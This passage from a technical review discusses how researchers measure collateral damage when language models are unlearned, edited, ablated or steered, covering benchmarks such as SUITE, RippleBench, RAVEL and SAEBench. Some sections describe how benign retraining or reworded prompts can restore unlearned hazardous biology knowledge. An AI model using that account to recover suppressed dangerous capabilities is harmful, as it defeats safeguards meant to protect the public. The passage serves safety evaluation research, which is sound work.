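For GradDiff, reusing questions was the more serious fault, because new questions from tiers 1 to 5 alone would have revealed heavy damage. For RMU, leaving out the neighbouring topics in tier 0 mattered more. New questions from tiers 1 to 5 would not have revealed the damage, because RMU's score on them rose slightly, from 36.0% to 37.6%, while its tier 0 score fell from 44% to zero.

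### Which overlap did worst in SUITE

Tier 0 lost the largest share of its score under all six methods. This doesn't contradict Chang and Lee's result, because they were removing everything about a person and so had no facts about the target to keep as a control set like tier 0.

Tiers 6 to 15 are a fairer comparison for the shared-form questions than tiers 1 to 5, because the training protected tiers 1 to 5 but not the shared-form questions. Under GradDiff, tiers 6 to 15 lost 61% of their original score and the shared-form questions lost 83%. The shared-form questions also lost more under NPO, PDU and JensUn. The two groups lost about the same under RMU, and only tiers 6 to 15 lost anything under JensUn++. Shared sentence form therefore usually predicted damage better than a loose connection in topic, but less well than being about the same shuttle.

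Shared words mattered most for RMU. Peleg and colleagues examined ten questions that use "Challenger" in other contexts, such as which company makes the Challenger car and which letter is the first to appear twice in the word. After training on the simpler set, RMU's model produced gibberish for all ten. When they wrote the word as "challenger", its answers were readable, although many were wrong. The forgetting was evidently tied to the capitalised word and not to its meaning. RMU's shared-word score fell only from 70% to 56%, probably because many questions in that set use other words from the topic.

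Training on SUITE's own questions, which include tier 0 and all three kinds of probe, reduced the damage. GradDiff's average over all control questions rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, compared with 51.1% for the original model. The researchers also used a learning rate ten times lower in that run, so the better questions may not account for all of the improvement.

Another test left one kind of probe out of JensUn++'s training at a time. Leaving out the shared-form questions lowered the overall average the most, from 50.5% to 48.5%. But the score on those questions fell by only two points, so this is weak evidence that they need special protection.

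### Are facts about the shuttle unrelated to the disaster?

The loss on tier 0 is a side effect only if the model should still get those facts right. One question is about the year Challenger first flew, 1983. The disaster three years later didn't change that date, so this is clearly a neighbour. Other facts are harder to separate, such as how many missions Challenger completed and why NASA built its replacement, Endeavour, because both depend on the shuttle's destruction.

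Comparing the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set wouldn't fully settle which losses count as damage, because the answer depends on which texts the forget set includes. Most texts about the shuttle mention the disaster. If the forget set included all of those texts, the retrained model would probably know little about the shuttle's first flight either, and losing that knowledge would be a consequence of the unlearning. The same loss would be damage if the forget set included only the passages about the disaster. Peleg and colleagues define the target as a list of specific facts and count the loss of any other fact as damage.

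Different training data can prevent some of the loss. With JensUn++, the model answered none of the tier 0 questions after training on the simpler set, but 36% after training on SUITE, close to the original 44%. SUITE's training data includes other questions about the shuttle, which teach the model what it should still answer. However, after unlearning all four topics in turn, the model still refused a question it should have answered, about what material covered the shuttle's nose cap.

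The purpose of the unlearning sometimes determines what counts as unrelated. Someone who removes Steve Jobs's medical history to protect his privacy presumably still wants the model to know about his career, even though both concern the same man.

#### How far the small question sets can be trusted

Each tier has only 25 test questions, so 44% is 11 correct answers and 36% is 9. The reported averages imply about 100 questions for shared form, 50 for shared words and 100 for general knowledge. The falls from 11 correct answers to none and from 36 to 6 on shared form are too large to attribute to chance, but the difference between 11 and 9 could easily be chance.

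Adding questions would not fix every weakness in the comparison, which uses only one topic and one small model. The original model also got 64 of the 100 shared-form questions wrong, so the score misses some changes, as it does on zsRE.

### Sentence form and the return of forgotten material

Sentence form also affects whether unlearning lasts. Later training on harmless data can restore what a model had unlearned. Hu and colleagues, who created the BLUR benchmark, attributed this mainly to similarity of topic. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that the sets closest in topic in BLUR's comparison had also received more training. When they gave each set the same amount of training, most of the difference disappeared.

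In experiments on TOFU, training on questions with the same form about other authors restored forgotten answers more readily than training on differently worded questions about the forgotten authors. The proposed explanation is that unlearning suppresses the answers' stock phrasing more than their facts, so training on that phrasing brings the facts back.

Yoon and colleagues also reworded the forget questions in many ways before unlearning. Forgotten answers then returned less readily, and the model kept more of its knowledge about the remaining authors, probably in part because it needed fewer training steps to forget. This supports the view that uniform wording in the forget set contributes to side effects.

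In the experiment on TOFU, the same-form questions were also closer to the forgotten ones in the model's internal representations. This closeness may be the more general cause of damage, since *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) and *GONE* (2026) both report larger losses for retained items that are closer to the forget set internally. But the TOFU experiment is ambiguous in the same way as the one on famous people. The same-form questions and the forgotten ones all asked for an author's full name, so they shared a relation as well as a form.

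## How does damage change with distance from the target?

When a control set divides inputs into related and unrelated, the measured damage depends on where researchers draw the line. SUITE instead uses ordered tiers, but people had to check the order by hand for each of four topics. Rinberg and colleagues automated the ordering in RippleBench, which plots a model's loss of accuracy against distance from the target. Researchers can then see how far the damage spreads without first deciding which questions should be unaffected.

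### From two groups to a curve

A concept in RippleBench is the subject of one Wikipedia article. Three quantities define the curve:

- **Change in accuracy on a concept:** Δ(c) = A(f, c) − A(f\*, c). Here A is the share of questions about concept c that a model answers correctly, f is the original model and f\* is the unlearned one. A positive value is a loss.
- **Distance between concepts:** d(t, c) is the place of c in a list of articles ranked by similarity to the target concept t. The target itself is at distance 0, and the most similar other article is at distance 1.
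- **Average change at each distance:** R(k) is the mean of Δ(c) over all pairs of target and concept for which d(t, c) = k.

A four-stage program builds the questions, using the language model Claude Sonnet 4 for every stage except the second:

1. The language model reads a test question about the target and names the Wikipedia topic it tests, such as anthrax.
2. A search program compares embeddings of Wikipedia articles and lists the 1,000 most similar to that topic, in order. For anthrax, "Anthrax weaponization" and "Bacilli" come near the top, and "Lobar pneumonia" comes further down.
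3. The language model extracts five to ten facts from each article.
4. It turns the facts into five multiple-choice questions with four options each.

Rinberg and colleagues used WMDP's 1,273 biology questions to derive 584 seed topics and 352,961 questions about 70,706 concepts. Each distance has about 2,700 questions, so chance variation in the curve is small.

### Losses near and far

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained the unlearned models and published the scores below. MT-Bench grades longer written answers.

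| Method | How it works | WMDP biology (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 70 | 64 | 7.8 |
| GradDiff | Raises error on forget texts, lowers it on retain texts | 25 | 52 | 1.3 |
| RMU | Pushes activations on forget texts in a random direction | 26 | 59 | 6.8 |
| RMU+LAT | Adds deliberate disturbances of the activations to RMU's training | 32 | 60 | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | Makes activations on harmful text resemble random noise | 29 | 59 | 7.1 |
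| ELM | Trains the model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject | 24 | 59 | 7.6 |
| RR | Turns activations on harmful text away from their original direction | 26 | 61 | 7.6 |
| TAR | Trains the model to resist later attempts to restore the knowledge | 28 | 54 | 1.2 |
| PB&J | Removes directions in the activations that are linked to the target | 31 | 63 | 7.8 |

All eight methods did less damage further from the target. Rinberg and colleagues present most of the results as charts, but they report that GradDiff and TAR cut accuracy at distance 1 by more than 25% compared with the original model. The losses from RMU+LAT, RR and PB&J were smaller. Some damage was still visible beyond distance 50. At the largest distances, RR and PB&J returned almost to the original accuracy, while GradDiff and TAR stayed well below it.

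The MT-Bench scores probably explain why GradDiff and TAR never recovered. Che and colleagues found that both models often struggled with basic fluency, and a model in that state will lose accuracy on any topic. This general damage was already visible in the MMLU scores, which fell 12 points for GradDiff and 10 for TAR. The curve adds more information about the other six methods, which lost only 1 to 5 points on MMLU.

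Rinberg and colleagues also tested eight stages of each method's training. Methods that caused more forgetting near the target also tended to do more damage at distances 50 and 500. RMU's damage grew steadily during training, whereas accuracy under ELM fell early and then partly recovered, so a method's curve also depends on when training stops.

Rinberg and colleagues repeated the test with ELM on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, and with RMU on Zephyr-7B, to see whether the curves depend on the model. For a given method, the losses at each distance were nearly identical across models. They conclude that the curve depends on the unlearning method and not on the model, but they tested six of the eight methods on only one model. The curves for different methods also rise and fall at the same distances, which they attribute to the questions. The shared questions could also explain some of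 the similarity between models.

### Does rank measure distance?

The list for influenza B virus shows what the ranks mean in a favourable case.

| Rank | Sample articles |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | Influenza A virus, H3N2 |
| 10–50 | Avian influenza, viral pneumonia |
| 50–100 | Rhinovirus, enterovirus |
| 100–250 | Virus-like particle |
| 250–500 | Herd immunity, DNA sequencing |
| 500 and above | Berkeley DB (a database program), lists of films |

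Rinberg and colleagues paid 61 crowd workers to check each stage of the program. The workers gave more than 5,200 responses about two sets of questions. One was a sample from the WMDP version that a language model had rated as easy, and the other came from 100 familiar topics such as photosynthesis.

| Task | Familiar topics: correct (%) | WMDP sample: correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Say which of two concepts is closer to the target | 43.1 | 61.7 |
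| Answer a question with the extracted facts in view | 71.0 | 75.8 |
| Answer a question without them | 46.3 | 47.6 |
| Match an article to its topic | 90.1 | 85.2 |
| Match a question to its topic | 84.6 | 95.8 |

The scores on the first task are low partly because workers could answer "equally related" or "I don't know". When one concept ranked in the top ten and the other was distant, 85% to 97% of the answers agreed with the program. When both were distant, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance. The ranking can therefore separate near concepts from distant ones, but not a concept at rank 200 from one at rank 600.

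Articles at the same rank can also differ in how closely they relate to their targets. Wikipedia has many articles about influenza and related subjects, so the article at rank 400 may still be closely related. For the Hadza people of Tanzania, who have few articles, the list may already have moved on to other subjects by rank 50. R(50) averages over both kinds of list.

A shared name can make unrelated subjects look close. Agent Orange is the name of a punk rock band as well as a herbicide that the US military used, so a search for the herbicide returns articles about the band. If the model still answers questions about the band correctly, it will seem to have kept knowledge close to the target.

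Rinberg and colleagues also plot the results against cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. This helps with the Hadza problem, because an article with low similarity counts as distant even if it is the fiftieth closest. The Agent Orange problem remains, because the embeddings place the band near the herbicide. Neither measure can show whether one fact depends on another, since both compare whole articles.

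Unlearning all the seed topics at once creates a further problem. The same article can appear on many lists, and each question enters the curve almost eight times on average. Suppose an article is third on the list for anthrax and 700th on the list for a fungal toxin. If unlearning damages the model's knowledge of that article, the loss counts at distance 3 and again at distance 700.

Counting each concept at its distance from every seed can make damage seem to spread further than it does. In a constructed example, a fifth of the concepts at distance 700 from one seed are within ten places of another seed. If those concepts lose 30 points and the rest lose nothing, the curve shows a loss of 6 points at distance 700. Rinberg and colleagues note that one could instead count each concept only at its distance from the nearest seed, but they chose the simpler average.

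Despite these faults, the general pattern that damage falls with distance is probably real, since *What Should LLMs Forget* and *GONE* found it when they measured distance inside the model.

### The gap beside the target

The eight methods lowered accuracy on WMDP's own biology questions to between 24% and 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy stayed much higher on RippleBench questions at distance 1. Rinberg and colleagues call this gap "the bomb next door".

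The sharp gap beside the target could mean that the unlearning was precise, removing hazardous details and leaving ordinary biology intact. But the methods may instead have suppressed particular wordings, in which case the model could still reveal the hazardous knowledge if asked differently. Rinberg and colleagues favour this second explanation, and add that words with several meanings, such as "mole", put some unrelated concepts at distance 1.

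The TOFU experiments by Yoon and colleagues give some support to their view, since unlearning suppressed the answers' stock phrasing more than their facts. But those models had learned the exact questions and answers they were later made to forget. Che and colleagues trained on up to 1,600 passages from WMDP's forget texts, not on its test questions, so their models cannot simply have learned to fail those questions.

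The retain texts and the facts behind every RippleBench question came from Wikipedia. Training may therefore have protected the kind of material that RippleBench tests, while suppressing material from the research papers behind WMDP's questions. If so, the gap would partly reflect the difference between an encyclopedia and a scientific paper.

The RippleBench questions may also be easier to answer without specialist knowledge. Without seeing the facts, crowd workers who gave an answer were right 61% to 65% of the time. The correct answer is option C in 44% of the questions and option A in only 10%, so a model could score 44% by always choosing C.

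Rinberg and colleagues point out that the imbalance is the same for the original and unlearned models, and conclude that it doesn't affect the measured change in accuracy. That holds only if unlearning doesn't change how the model guesses. A damaged model that guesses A by default will appear to have lost far more knowledge than one that guesses C.

The RippleBench paper rules out a fault in the benchmark because the crowd workers' accuracy hardly changed with distance. However, that check covered only RippleBench questions at distance 1 and beyond, not WMDP's own questions. A better test would use RippleBench's 2,466 questions about the seed topics themselves. If the unlearned models also do well on those, the gap between WMDP and RippleBench at distance 1 comes from the different questions, not from the move to a neighbouring topic.

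#### Free answers show more damage nearby

Multiple-choice questions may also miss damage close to the target. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, tested a Zephyr-7B model that had been trained with RMU to unlearn WMDP's biology texts. They took keywords from 200 of the forget texts and had a language model write harmless, open-ended questions about those keywords. A second language model removed invalid questions and any that could be answered from the forget texts, leaving 105 of 1,000.

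The original model's answers scored 7.8 out of 10 on average, and none received the lowest score. After unlearning, the average was 4.5, and 48 of the 105 answers received the lowest score, usually because they were incomplete or gibberish. For example, the model could no longer coherently explain how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry. The model's MMLU score had fallen only from 58.5% to 57.4%.

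These results don't directly contradict RippleBench, because the two tests used different questions as well as different formats. Ko and colleagues built every question around a term from the forget texts. The RMU model may have been reacting to those terms, as it did to the capitalised word "Challenger" in SUITE, without having lost the knowledge. Either way, the high multiple-choice scores at distance 1 don't show that the model remains usable there.

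### Which curve would be right?

Rinberg and colleagues do not say what a good curve looks like. If the target is a fixed list of dangerous facts, accuracy should drop at distance 0 and return to normal at distance 1. If the model must also lose the ordinary biology that someone could use to work out those facts, a gradual slope could be better.

No single pattern of damage over distance can be right for every seed topic, because the neighbours differ. "Anthrax weaponization" is one of the closest articles to anthrax, and a model that has unlearned bioweapons should do badly on it. The model should still know about bacilli, which are also close to anthrax. RippleBench places both at a short distance and averages the losses.

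In a constructed example, ten concepts, five hazardous and five harmless, are the same distance from a target. The original model answers 80% of the questions about each concept correctly.

| Unlearned model | Accuracy on hazardous concepts (%) | Accuracy on harmless concepts (%) | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets only what it should | 25 | 80 | 27.5 |
| Forgets only what it should have kept | 80 | 25 | 27.5 |
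| Loses some of everything | 52.5 | 52.5 | 27.5 |

All three models produce the same point on the curve, although the first is ideal and the second is the worst possible. The curve can be drawn before anyone decides which concepts are hazardous, but telling the models apart requires that decision. The crowd workers' judgements can't settle it, because the workers were asked which concepts were more closely related, not which ones the model should forget.

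Repairing damage near the target can also restore what was removed. In another experiment, Ko and colleagues made Mistral-7B unlearn harmful answers about subjects such as weapons and drug abuse. They then trained it on the harmless neighbouring questions and on other questions it could no longer answer. With ordinary training, the average score on the neighbouring questions rose from 3.5 to 7.5, slightly above the original 7.3, but 10% of the model's responses to the harmful prompts became harmful again. When they instead trained the model to match its original predictions, 90% of those responses became harmful again. The recovery on the neighbouring questions may be overstated, because the test reused the training questions.

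### A distant question in a nearby prompt

RippleBench assigns a distance to each concept, but a question about a distant concept can appear in a prompt that also mentions the target. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measures forget-adjacent utility, which is how well an unlearned model answers harmless questions in such prompts. "Adjacent" describes the prompt, so the question itself may be about algebra or accounting.

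They use MMLU questions and bring them closer to WMDP in three ways:

- **Altered option:** a term linked to the forget texts replaces one wrong option, as in Hu and colleagues' altered MMLU questions.
- **WMDP question first:** a WMDP question and its answer come before the MMLU question, but only the answer to the MMLU question counts.
- **Warning label:** the prompt begins with "Context label: biosecurity risk."

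Putting a WMDP question first follows a test in *SEPS* (2025). In that test, a question about forgotten material disrupted the answer to a harmless question, whichever came first.

Ling and colleagues also propose an unlearning method, RA², short for Retain-Anchored Attraction. RMU's random push can take the activations for forget texts to a region that later layers cannot use. RA² moves them towards activations that the model already produces for harmless text. It stores 5,000 of those as anchors and minimises

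λ₁ · Σⱼ αⱼ · (1 − cos(u, rⱼ)) + λ₂ · ‖h\* − h‖²

averaged over the training texts. Here u is the activation for a token in a forget text, rⱼ is one of its few nearest anchors, and αⱼ is a weight that is larger for closer anchors. The first term falls as u turns towards those anchors. In the second term, h and h\* are the original and changed activations for a token in a retain text, so the term penalises changes to harmless material. The settings λ₁ and λ₂ control the balance.

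The table shows accuracy for Zephyr-7B, in percent, averaged over ten training runs.

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | Altered option | WMDP question first | Warning label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 | 53.1 |
| RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 | 50.2 |
| RMU+LAT | 30.6 | 57.5 | 46.7 | 24.5 | 42.3 |
| RA² | 29.8 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 | 56.7 |

RMU, RMU+LAT and RA² score within about 1 point of one another on MMLU. But when a WMDP question came before the MMLU question, RMU's accuracy fell to 29.5% and RMU+LAT's to 24.5%, about what guessing would give. RA² scored 42.2%, still almost 14 points below the original model. The original model loses little accuracy from the added question, so unlearning must have caused most of the drop. BLUR did not include this comparison for its combined questions.

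On the newer Qwen3-8B, RA² scored 50.6% on the same test and RMU scored 44.5%, compared with 73.0% for the original model. Part of RA²'s advantage over RMU came from better general performance, since its MMLU score was also 9 points higher.

The damage is easier to see in a written answer. After RMU, Zephyr-7B could still name chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green. When Ling and colleagues added a note that the question appeared in a biosecurity review, the model produced gibberish, even though the question's topic was no closer to bioweapons than before.

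Ling and colleagues helped isolate the cause by reversing the first term of RA², so that it pushed activations away from the anchors with the same strength. The original and reversed versions scored almost the same on WMDP biology (29.3% and 29.5%) and on MMLU (56.6% and 57.1%). But with a WMDP question first, accuracy was 43.0% for the original version and 24.0% for the reversed one.

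## What counts as unrelated when part of a model is ablated or steered?

Researchers often ablate part of a model to find out what it does, whereas people who edit a fact or unlearn a topic can name their target. Ablation researchers use control tasks both to measure damage and to work out what the part does, so a lower control score could mean that the ablation caused unintended damage or that the part's function includes the control task.

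The five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B seemed specific to maths because removing them barely affected general tasks. Suppose history scores had also fallen by 10 points. The ablation might have disturbed the whole network, which would be an off-target effect. Or the model might use the same heads for history, perhaps to handle dates. In the second case, history would not count as unrelated, and the researchers would have described the heads too narrowly.

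The same doubt applies to steering. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026), who steer a model towards Hindi or Spanish, warn that a neuron associated with Hindi may also take part in unrelated computations. If changing that neuron makes the model worse at arithmetic, the harm is real, but the result also shows that it was wrong to call it a "Hindi neuron".

### Changing one attribute of a city

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, test whether part of a model's activations carries one attribute of an entity and no others. For cities, the attributes are country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and timezone. The test swaps a feature, which here means a direction or group of directions in the activations, between two cities:

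1. Run the model on a sentence about Tokyo and record the value of the feature.
2. Ask which continent Paris is in, and replace the feature's value with the one from Tokyo. If the feature carries the continent, the answer should change from Europe to Asia.
3. Make the same replacement while asking which language people in Paris speak. The answer should still be French.

For an attribute A out of n attributes, the scores are

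Cause(A) = share of questions about A whose answer changes to the other city's

Iso(A) = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ (share of questions about B whose answer stays correct), summed over every other attribute B

Disentangle(A) = ½ · [Cause(A) + Iso(A)]

The isolation score, Iso, measures specificity. It is best read alongside the cause score, because the average of the two can mislead. An intervention that did nothing would average about 48%, since Llama2-7B already answers about 95% of the questions correctly. By the same average, replacing the whole activation scored only 40.5%, and the best method scored 60.1%.

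The table compares two ways of finding a feature, tested on cities that did not appear in training. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a set of directions so that swapping them changes the target attribute. Multi-task DAS also trains them so that the swap leaves the other attributes unchanged. Scores are in percent.

| Attribute | DAS: cause | DAS: isolation | Multi-task DAS: cause | Multi-task DAS: isolation |
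|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Longitude | 56.6 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 |
| Latitude | 63.2 | 52.7 | 47.6 | 91.4 |
| Continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Timezone | 74.0 | 71.0 | 62.4 | 92.9 |

Training for isolation raised the isolation score by 22 to 53 points but lowered the cause score by 11 to 22. Country had the lowest isolation score under both methods.

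### Should Paris stay in Europe if it moves to Japan?

Country is also the attribute for which it makes least sense to require that the others stay unchanged. A country determines its continent, as Huang and colleagues point out, so if Paris were in Japan it would be in Asia. Yet the isolation score requires the continent to remain Europe, so a feature that changed the country and scored 100% would make the model place Paris in both Japan and Europe. A feature that changed only country and continent would score 80% for isolation.

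In an edited model, that would be a failure to update a consequence. It isn't necessarily a fault in RAVEL, which tests how a model stores attributes rather than what would be true if Paris moved. A model could store country and continent separately, and swapping one without the other is a way to test this. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may be inseparable, and treat inseparability as evidence about how the model organises its knowledge.

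Their results for pairs of attributes only partly follow the links in the world.

| Pair | Link in the world | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Country and language | The country often indicates the language | Hard to separate, even with multi-task DAS |
| Latitude and longitude | Neither determines the other | Hard to separate, even with multi-task DAS |
| Continent and timezone | Most timezone names begin with the continent, as in Asia/Shanghai | The DAS feature for continent also changed the timezone 62% of the time; multi-task DAS separated them much better |
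| Language and continent | Loose | Separable |

The result for latitude and longitude is the clearest side effect, because changing a city's latitude gives no reason to change its longitude. Both answers are numbers in a similar format, which may be why changing one also changes the other. In unlearning, too, a shared form often predicted damage better than a shared topic. For country and language, the same result could be a consequence of the intended change, a side effect or both.

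Later benchmarks keep RAVEL's rule. *MIB* (2025), which compares methods for finding such features, uses only a city's country, continent and language, and treats these closely linked attributes as separate variables. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal result as a model that places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language.

Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, write the rule as a formula for the answer that a swap should produce:

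target = γ · q(source) + (1 − γ) · q(base)

Here q is the set of probabilities that the unchanged model gives to the possible answers. The base is the question about Paris and the source is the text about Tokyo. The switch γ is 1 if the question is about the changed attribute and 0 otherwise. Muratore and Mathis take q from the model, so they don't need an answer key. They still have to set γ themselves, and they can't determine from the model's behaviour whether γ should be 1 for the continent when the country changes.

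### Ablating the features of one class

Karvonen and colleagues also test side effects by ablation in SAEBench, which evaluates sparse autoencoders. These networks rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept.

Their test, targeted probe perturbation, uses sets of related classes, such as the professions of people in short biographies. For each class, the researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that recognises the class from the activations. They find the features most relevant to one class, set them to zero and measure how much accuracy each probe loses. A high score means the probe for the chosen class loses much more accuracy than the others.

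The other classes are therefore the control set, and the score depends on which classes the researcher includes. In a hypothetical example, zeroing the features for "nurse" lowers the nurse probe by 30 points, the surgeon probe by 20 and the poet probe by 2. The gap between the nurse probe and the control is 10 points if surgeon is the only control and 28 if poet is. Zeroing a feature for medical language could cause the whole loss on surgeon. Calling that loss damage would be odd, because a surgeon's biography does contain medical language.

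The test also uses only stored activations, so it measures whether a probe can still recognise surgeons but not whether the model can still write about them. It has no controls from outside the set of classes, such as grammar or arithmetic.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found more basic problems. He tested autoencoders at many stages of training and found that when the test ablated 50 or more features, the score fell as training continued. He also trained 35 autoencoders on artificial data for which he knew the true features. With ten features ablated, the rank correlation between the score and how well an autoencoder had recovered the true features was −0.03, essentially none. It rose to 0.60 with 500 features ablated, but at that setting further training lowered the score on a real model.

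Scores also varied between repeated runs on the same autoencoder. With 50 features ablated, the average score was 0.094, and two single runs would have to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. A small gain on this test is therefore poor evidence that a new autoencoder separates concepts better.

The combined score in SAEBench's version of RAVEL is much steadier, with a standard deviation of only 0.001 over five runs, but the cause score had a standard deviation of 0.019. Since the combined score is the average of cause and isolation, isolation must have moved by almost the same amount in the opposite direction. The measured side effects therefore changed by about 0.02 from run to run.

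### Steering towards C#

Researchers can check steering for side effects on prompts unrelated to the steered behaviour. In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) studied why code-writing models tend to use Python when a prompt doesn't name a language. They tried to steer ten such models towards Rust, C# or PHP at strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8.

They used two control prompts, a translation from English to French and a piece of Python to complete. The table shows how often the output of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B counted as C# when they steered it towards C#.

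| Strength | Target prompts classed as C# | Control prompts classed as C# | C# markers in the control outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 126 |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 128 |

Without the controls, all three strengths would look equally good. At strengths of 4 and above, even the French translation counted as C#, so the steering was affecting more than the choice of programming language. The outputs may not have been real C# programs. Kumar and colleagues report that text becomes repetitive at high strengths, and their list of C# tokens includes the semicolon, so a long run of semicolons might have counted as C#.

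The clean result at strength 2 is less impressive than it looks because the target prompts explicitly ask for C#, and the smaller 7-billion-parameter model scored 100% on such prompts without steering. A prompt marked as Python is a better test because steering has to overcome the model's preference for Python. Kumar and colleagues measure that preference on a scale from −1 for Python to 1 for the target language. In a run that selected what to steer from 40 candidate components, strength 2 moved it only from −0.934 to −0.902. C# syntax did not become the most likely next token at any strength.

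Kumar and colleagues conclude that a convincing case needs a shift in preference, a change in the most likely next token, and clean controls. Steering the same model towards PHP at strength 2 appears to produce all three results. The preference rose to 0.605, PHP syntax became the most likely next token, and neither control prompt counted as PHP.

Whether the Python control counts as unrelated depends on the purpose of the change. A half-written Python function should stay in Python if the aim is to change the model's default programming language, but converting it is a success if the aim is to make the model write C# everywhere. The French translation should stay the same in both cases.

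Kumar and colleagues also tested whether steering affected performance on two harder coding tasks: finding duplicate code and finding defects. Accuracy stayed at or close to 50%, and they infer that the steering changed syntax and not ability. But the unsteered model also scored 50%, the same as guessing, so a loss of ability could not have shown up on these tasks.

### What can a small fixed panel show?

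Two control prompts can reveal a severe failure but can't show how common milder ones are. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, has the researcher fix a panel of off-target prompts as part of the problem. The off-target loss is the average change over the panel:

L_off = (1/n) · Σⱼ d(o(f, xⱼ), o(f\*, xⱼ))

Here o is typically the model's prediction for the next token after prompt xⱼ, f and f\* are the original and changed models, and d is a measure of difference such as KL divergence. An intervention passes if L_off is no higher than a chosen limit, the model comes close enough to the target behaviour, and the total change to the activations is small enough. Zhang calls this a certificate and says it applies only to the chosen prompts.

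Suppose the panel has 32 questions, drawn at random from a large pool, and the intervention changes none of the answers. At 95% confidence, the intervention could still change up to about 9% of the answers in the pool. If it changes 5% of them, a panel of 32 will show no changes about 19% of the time. The result applies only to the pool the questions came from, so 32 general-knowledge questions can't show whether the neighbours are unharmed.

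KL divergence makes a small panel more useful because it detects shifts in probability that are too small to change an answer. A side effect that touches nearly every prompt should therefore show up on a panel of 32 questions. Damage to one narrow topic probably won't, unless one of the questions is about that topic. Even then, averaging can hide the damage, since a divergence of 1.6 on one question and zero on the other 31 gives the same average as a divergence of 0.05 on every question.

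A fixed panel is better for comparing interventions. If two steering methods are tested on the same 32 questions, a difference between their scores can't come from one method getting easier questions. This advantage weakens if researchers also use the panel to design the intervention. Zhang's general procedure first chooses an intervention partly for its low predicted effect on the off-target prompts, then measures the actual effect on the same prompts. As with unlearning methods that train on a retain set, a fair test needs questions that weren't used in the design.

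Zhang also requires that the target prompts and the panel share no prompts. The two can still be related, because the panel could contain a reworded target question, and the loss would then treat the intended change as harm.

### Sham runs and matched random interventions

A sham run repeats the whole test with the intervention switched off. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) used sham runs to test whether models can detect changes to their activations. A model that always answers yes is right whenever there is a change but wrong in every sham run. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same yes-or-no answer in every trial that could be scored, so its answers carried no information about the intervention.

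A sham run, such as steering at strength zero, measures how often the control answers change anyway, because of random sampling or something else in the procedure. If 6% of those answers change in the sham run and 8% change after steering, steering didn't cause most of the 8%.

But researchers can't use a sham run to distinguish a specific effect from the general disruption that almost any intervention would cause. They need a random intervention of comparable size for that, and they have matched size in several ways.

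| Comparison | What it keeps the same | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sham run | Prompts and scoring | The answers would have changed anyway | Any intervention might have done this |
| Random components | Number of components | Changing any set of that size has this effect | The chosen components may simply matter more to the whole network |
| Random direction of equal length | Size of the change to the activations | Any push of that size has this effect | The random push may disturb the model less |
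| Random direction of equal effect | Disturbance to the model's output | Any equally disruptive push has this effect | Whether the change was unwanted |

Kumar and colleagues compared each set of components they found with 30 random sets of the same size. One of their results shows why matching the size isn't enough. When they copied activations from C# prompts into CodeLlama-7B while it read Python prompts, its preference moved 0.43 further towards Python, although they had expected it to move towards C#. This shift was significantly different from the random sets' result.

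Copying the activations caused general disruption, though on that evidence alone the components might seem to suppress C#. When Kumar and colleagues copied activations one component at a time and added up the effects, the totals were almost the same for Rust, C# and PHP (−0.46, −0.43 and −0.46). Their explanation is that activations from the middle of a C# function don't fit a prompt that has just specified Python, so the model falls back on its safest continuation. The random sets hadn't revealed this because they caused much less disruption.

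Matching a random direction to the chosen one by length has a similar weakness. A model's activations vary mainly along certain directions, and a random direction is nearly at right angles to them. Ferrara points out that a random push therefore does less damage than a chosen push of the same length, which makes the chosen one look more distinctive than it is. He proposes adjusting the random push until it disturbs the model's output as much as the chosen one does.

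In a study of side effects, researchers have to make that adjustment using inputs outside the control set. If they matched the disturbance on the control questions, the matching itself would give the two interventions similar off-target scores. They could instead match the effect on the target and then compare the control scores.

Matching on effect would help settle the history example. Suppose a random ablation lowers the maths score as much as removing the five heads does. If it also lowers the history score by 10 points, general damage explains the loss. If it lowers the history score by only 2 points, the model probably uses those heads for history. A researcher studying the heads would then have to revise the description of what they do, while a developer who wanted to remove only maths would still count the history loss as a side effect. Matching is difficult in practice. Ferrara achieved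 it for one of the eight models in his main experiment, overshot on a second and used random directions of a standard length for the other six.

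## Can a rule decide what an intervention should leave unchanged?

When an intervention changes an answer, a researcher can usually think of a reason why the answer should or shouldn't have changed. Researchers therefore need a rule that settles which answers should stay the same before anyone looks at the results. There are three main candidates. The first, from philosophy, keeps whatever a rational person would still believe after learning the target. The second, from unlearning research, keeps whatever a model would know if it had never seen the deleted data. The third starts from the purpose of the change, such as complying with a privacy law.

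### What a rational person would still believe

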